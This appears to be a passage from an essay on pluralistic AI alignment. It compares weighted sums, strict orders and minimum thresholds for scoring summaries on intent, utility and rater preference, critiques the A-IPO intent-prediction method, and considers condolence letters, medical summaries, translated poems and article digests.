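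John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for the weighted sum in 1955. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, he proved that a decision-maker must maximize a fixed weighted sum of people's utilities if everyone, including the decision-maker, follows the axioms of expected utility theory and the decision-maker prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone else does. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It also assumes that people share the same beliefs, which is false if Mara has read a letter from customs that nobody else has seen.

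Harsanyi's sum adds up how well things go for people, and the contractor has almost nothing at stake in Mara's email, so the contractor's preference is useful mainly as evidence of what would be good for Mara or Tom. If designers have already scored intent and utility, giving rater preference its own weight may count some of the same evidence twice.

A weighted sum also allows a gain in utility to make up for a falsehood. The summary that moves the delivery date to 20 June (D) delights Tom's customer, so it gets 10 for utility if the customer's happiness is the only measure. If it also gets 2 for intent, and 5 from hurried raters who miss the error, then with weights of 0.1 for intent, 0.8 for utility and 0.1 for rater preference, D scores 8.7 and B scores 8.3. A minimum of 5 for intent would exclude D however useful it was.

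A strict order with intent first would also exclude D, but the lower standards would almost never matter, because exact ties are rare when scores are finely graded. Designers can avoid this by grading intent only as pass or fail, according to whether the summary misreports Mara. A, B and C would all pass, and B would win on utility. The strict order would then be almost the same as a minimum.

### The decision inside the numbers

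The choice of weights and minimums can matter as much as the choice of rule. A wins the weighted sum, 7.3 to C's 7.2, when the weights are 0.7 for intent, 0.2 for utility and 0.1 for rater preference. If the weights for intent and utility are swapped, B wins with 8.0. Under the third rule, raising the minimum for intent from 5 to 7 excludes B, and C wins. Raising it to 8 leaves only A.

Changing the scale can have the same effect. If designers score utility out of 30 instead of 10 and add the three scores, B beats C by 38 to 37. In practice, utility might be a percentage of correct answers and rater preference a reward model's score, which has no natural unit. "Equal weights" therefore means little until designers decide how many correct answers are worth one point of reward.

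The result also depends on who scores intent. A contractor might give B a 6 because it is accurate. Mara wanted Tom to hire somebody, so she might give B a 3 and C a 5. With a minimum of 5, B would win with the contractor's scores and C would win with Mara's.

A designer who enters "m = 5" in a configuration file has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, how much to weigh Mara's wishes against Tom's needs. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), every decision about a shared AI system creates "winners" and "losers".

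Designers can't avoid this problem by leaving out explicit weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the right weights are often unknown and proposes maximizing the worst score instead. This rule would select C, because its lowest score is 7, but the scores would still need a common scale. If designers ask raters for a single overall preference, the raters do the weighting themselves. Coyne, who recommends separate pipelines for different qualities, points out that any single reward signal contains an implicit weighting. Somebody still has to decide whether the designers, experts or a representative group should settle conflicts between the qualities.

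Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", in which an alignment process gives a false sense of ethical compliance. A company could do this by advertising a fidelity minimum so low that every summary passes. Publishing examples in which the minimum changed which summary won would make this harder.

### Training on a guess about intent

All three rules need a score for intent, and often nobody can ask the person concerned. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, train a model to guess it. They are interested in what the requester wants, not what the author of a source text meant. Their method has three main steps:

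1. A language model breaks the request into smaller questions, and the system looks up related facts on Wikipedia and keeps those that pass a fact-check.
2. A classifier uses the request and these facts to predict the requester's intent.
3. Training rewards the main model for answers that resemble the predicted intent, as well as for those that people preferred.

The new reward is

reward = ordinary reward + λ · similarity(answer, predicted intent)

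This is a weighted sum, with λ as the weight on intent. Wang and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and kept the one that worked best on validation data.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the similarity to the predicted intent is 0.8 for the preferred answer and 0.3 for the rejected one. The new term adds 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 0.25, to the log-odds that the preferred answer wins, which raises a 50% prediction to 56%. Wang and colleagues prove that the term improves the fit to the data whenever the preferred answer is closer to the predicted intent than the rejected one.

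But the fit can improve without the model writing answers closer to the intent. Similarity is measured on answers that already exist, so it improves the prediction before the model has learned anything. If raters favour an answer by 3 to 1, the log-odds are about 1.10. When similarity contributes 0.25, the model's own probabilities need to contribute only the other 0.85. Experiments would have to show whether the method improves what the model writes.

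In the main experiment, the method raised GPT2-Large's win rate from 43.3% to 68.1%. The paper's abstract reports this gain of 24.8 points, which is measured against a model without any of this training. Direct preference optimization reached 58.6%, and GDPO, an earlier method that takes account of different groups' beliefs, reached 61.8%, so the gain over these two methods was about 6 to 10 points. For another model, Pythia-2.8B, the gain over GDPO was only 2.7 points.

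The similarity term seemed to help. GPT2-Large's win rate fell to 62.1% without it, and to 58.4% when the researchers kept the term but replaced each predicted intent with a fixed average. Both models are very small by current standards, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

The win rate on the REAL-PREF benchmark measures how well a model responds to clues about intent that GPT-4 wrote into the questions, as judged by GPT-4. It does not measure whether people got what they wanted, because no real requesters evaluated the answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 an intent from one of 231 categories, covering subjects such as food, religion and music. GPT-4 then wrote a question containing clues to the intent, an answer that respected it and an answer that ignored it. Human annotators checked the data, but GPT-4 also judged whether the trained model's answers beat the reference answers.

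Another of the paper's benchmarks uses American opinion surveys and treats the most popular answer to each question as the preferred one. That is an odd test for a method whose stated aim is to stop models from overlooking minority opinions.

The paper's example shows the risk of guessing. A user asks which drink most likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease, and the system's prompts list "Muslim" among the possible inferences from the name. Many Muslims don't drink alcohol, but this man might, and a doctor would ask him. The prompts do tell the model not to state someone's religion based on a name alone, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong guesses could reinforce stereotypes.

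### Four questions for four kinds of text

The best rule depends on the text. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that people should ask whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. For a particular text, designers can ask four more specific questions:

| Text | In whose name does it speak? | Who bears the cost of error? | Who holds the relevant information? | Whom can designers or the model ask? |
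|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence letter | The sender | The bereaved person and the sender | Mostly the sender | The sender |
| Lay medical summary | Partly the researchers | The patient | The researchers, and patients who know what confuses them | Usually both |
| Translated poem | The poet | The poet and the reader | The poet, and people who know both languages | Bilingual judges, and the poet if alive |
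| Digest of someone else's article | The digest's publisher, reporting the author's views | The reader and the author | The author | The reader, but seldom the author |

Suppose Tom asks a model for a condolence letter to a customer whose father has died. Tom will sign it, so his intent should come first, and the model should ask what, if anything, he remembers about the father. Raters can catch a tactless phrase, but they might like the line "I will always remember his laugh" without knowing that Tom never met the man. Testing which letter consoles best would mean experimenting on grieving people. People could reasonably disagree about how much the model should polish the letter, because some bereaved readers would prefer a clumsy one that Tom wrote himself.

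For a lay medical summary, it works well to set a minimum for fidelity and then select for utility. An error can harm the patient, who usually can't check the summary against the study. Researchers or other specialists should therefore check that the summary reports the findings accurately and doesn't overstate them. Of the summaries that pass, designers should choose the one patients understand best in tests.

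Designers who agree on having a minimum standard could still disagree about where to set it. Suppose 90% of patients understand a summary without a certain warning, and 70% understand a longer version that includes it. The warning matters to one patient in 200. A designer who wants the most patients to understand would leave it out, while one who worries most about serious harm would keep it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that judgments about harm should sometimes give priority to the people most directly affected, which is a reason to keep the warning.

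It is harder to set a minimum for a translated poem. To keep a rhyme, a translator may have to change an image, and people disagree about which loss is worse. A living poet can say whether the image matters but may not know the new language. Readers who know only that language can judge whether the translation works as a poem, but not whether it is faithful. Bilingual judges who know poetry are therefore the best raters, though they will disagree about how much the poet's intention should count.

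Designers may not need to settle that disagreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when an AI system does little harm to other people, different groups can use systems that suit their goals. A model could offer one reader a literal translation and another a rhymed one, as long as it labels each one.

A digest of someone else's article is like a summary of Mara's email, except that the author and the reader are usually strangers. The reader should choose the digest's length and focus. The author has a claim to accurate reporting, but nobody can consult the author about every digest. Designers could have authors or publishers check a sample, as the European broadcasters did with news answers, and give authors a way to report errors.

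Authors may also want people to read the original article, which a good digest can make unnecessary. A survey of readers wouldn't settle how much this matters. In a similar example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but there may still be good reasons to give copyright holders a veto. A veto over digests, however, would let authors block accurate summaries of their weakest arguments. People who agree that a digest must be accurate could still disagree about whether it should leave readers a reason to open the article.
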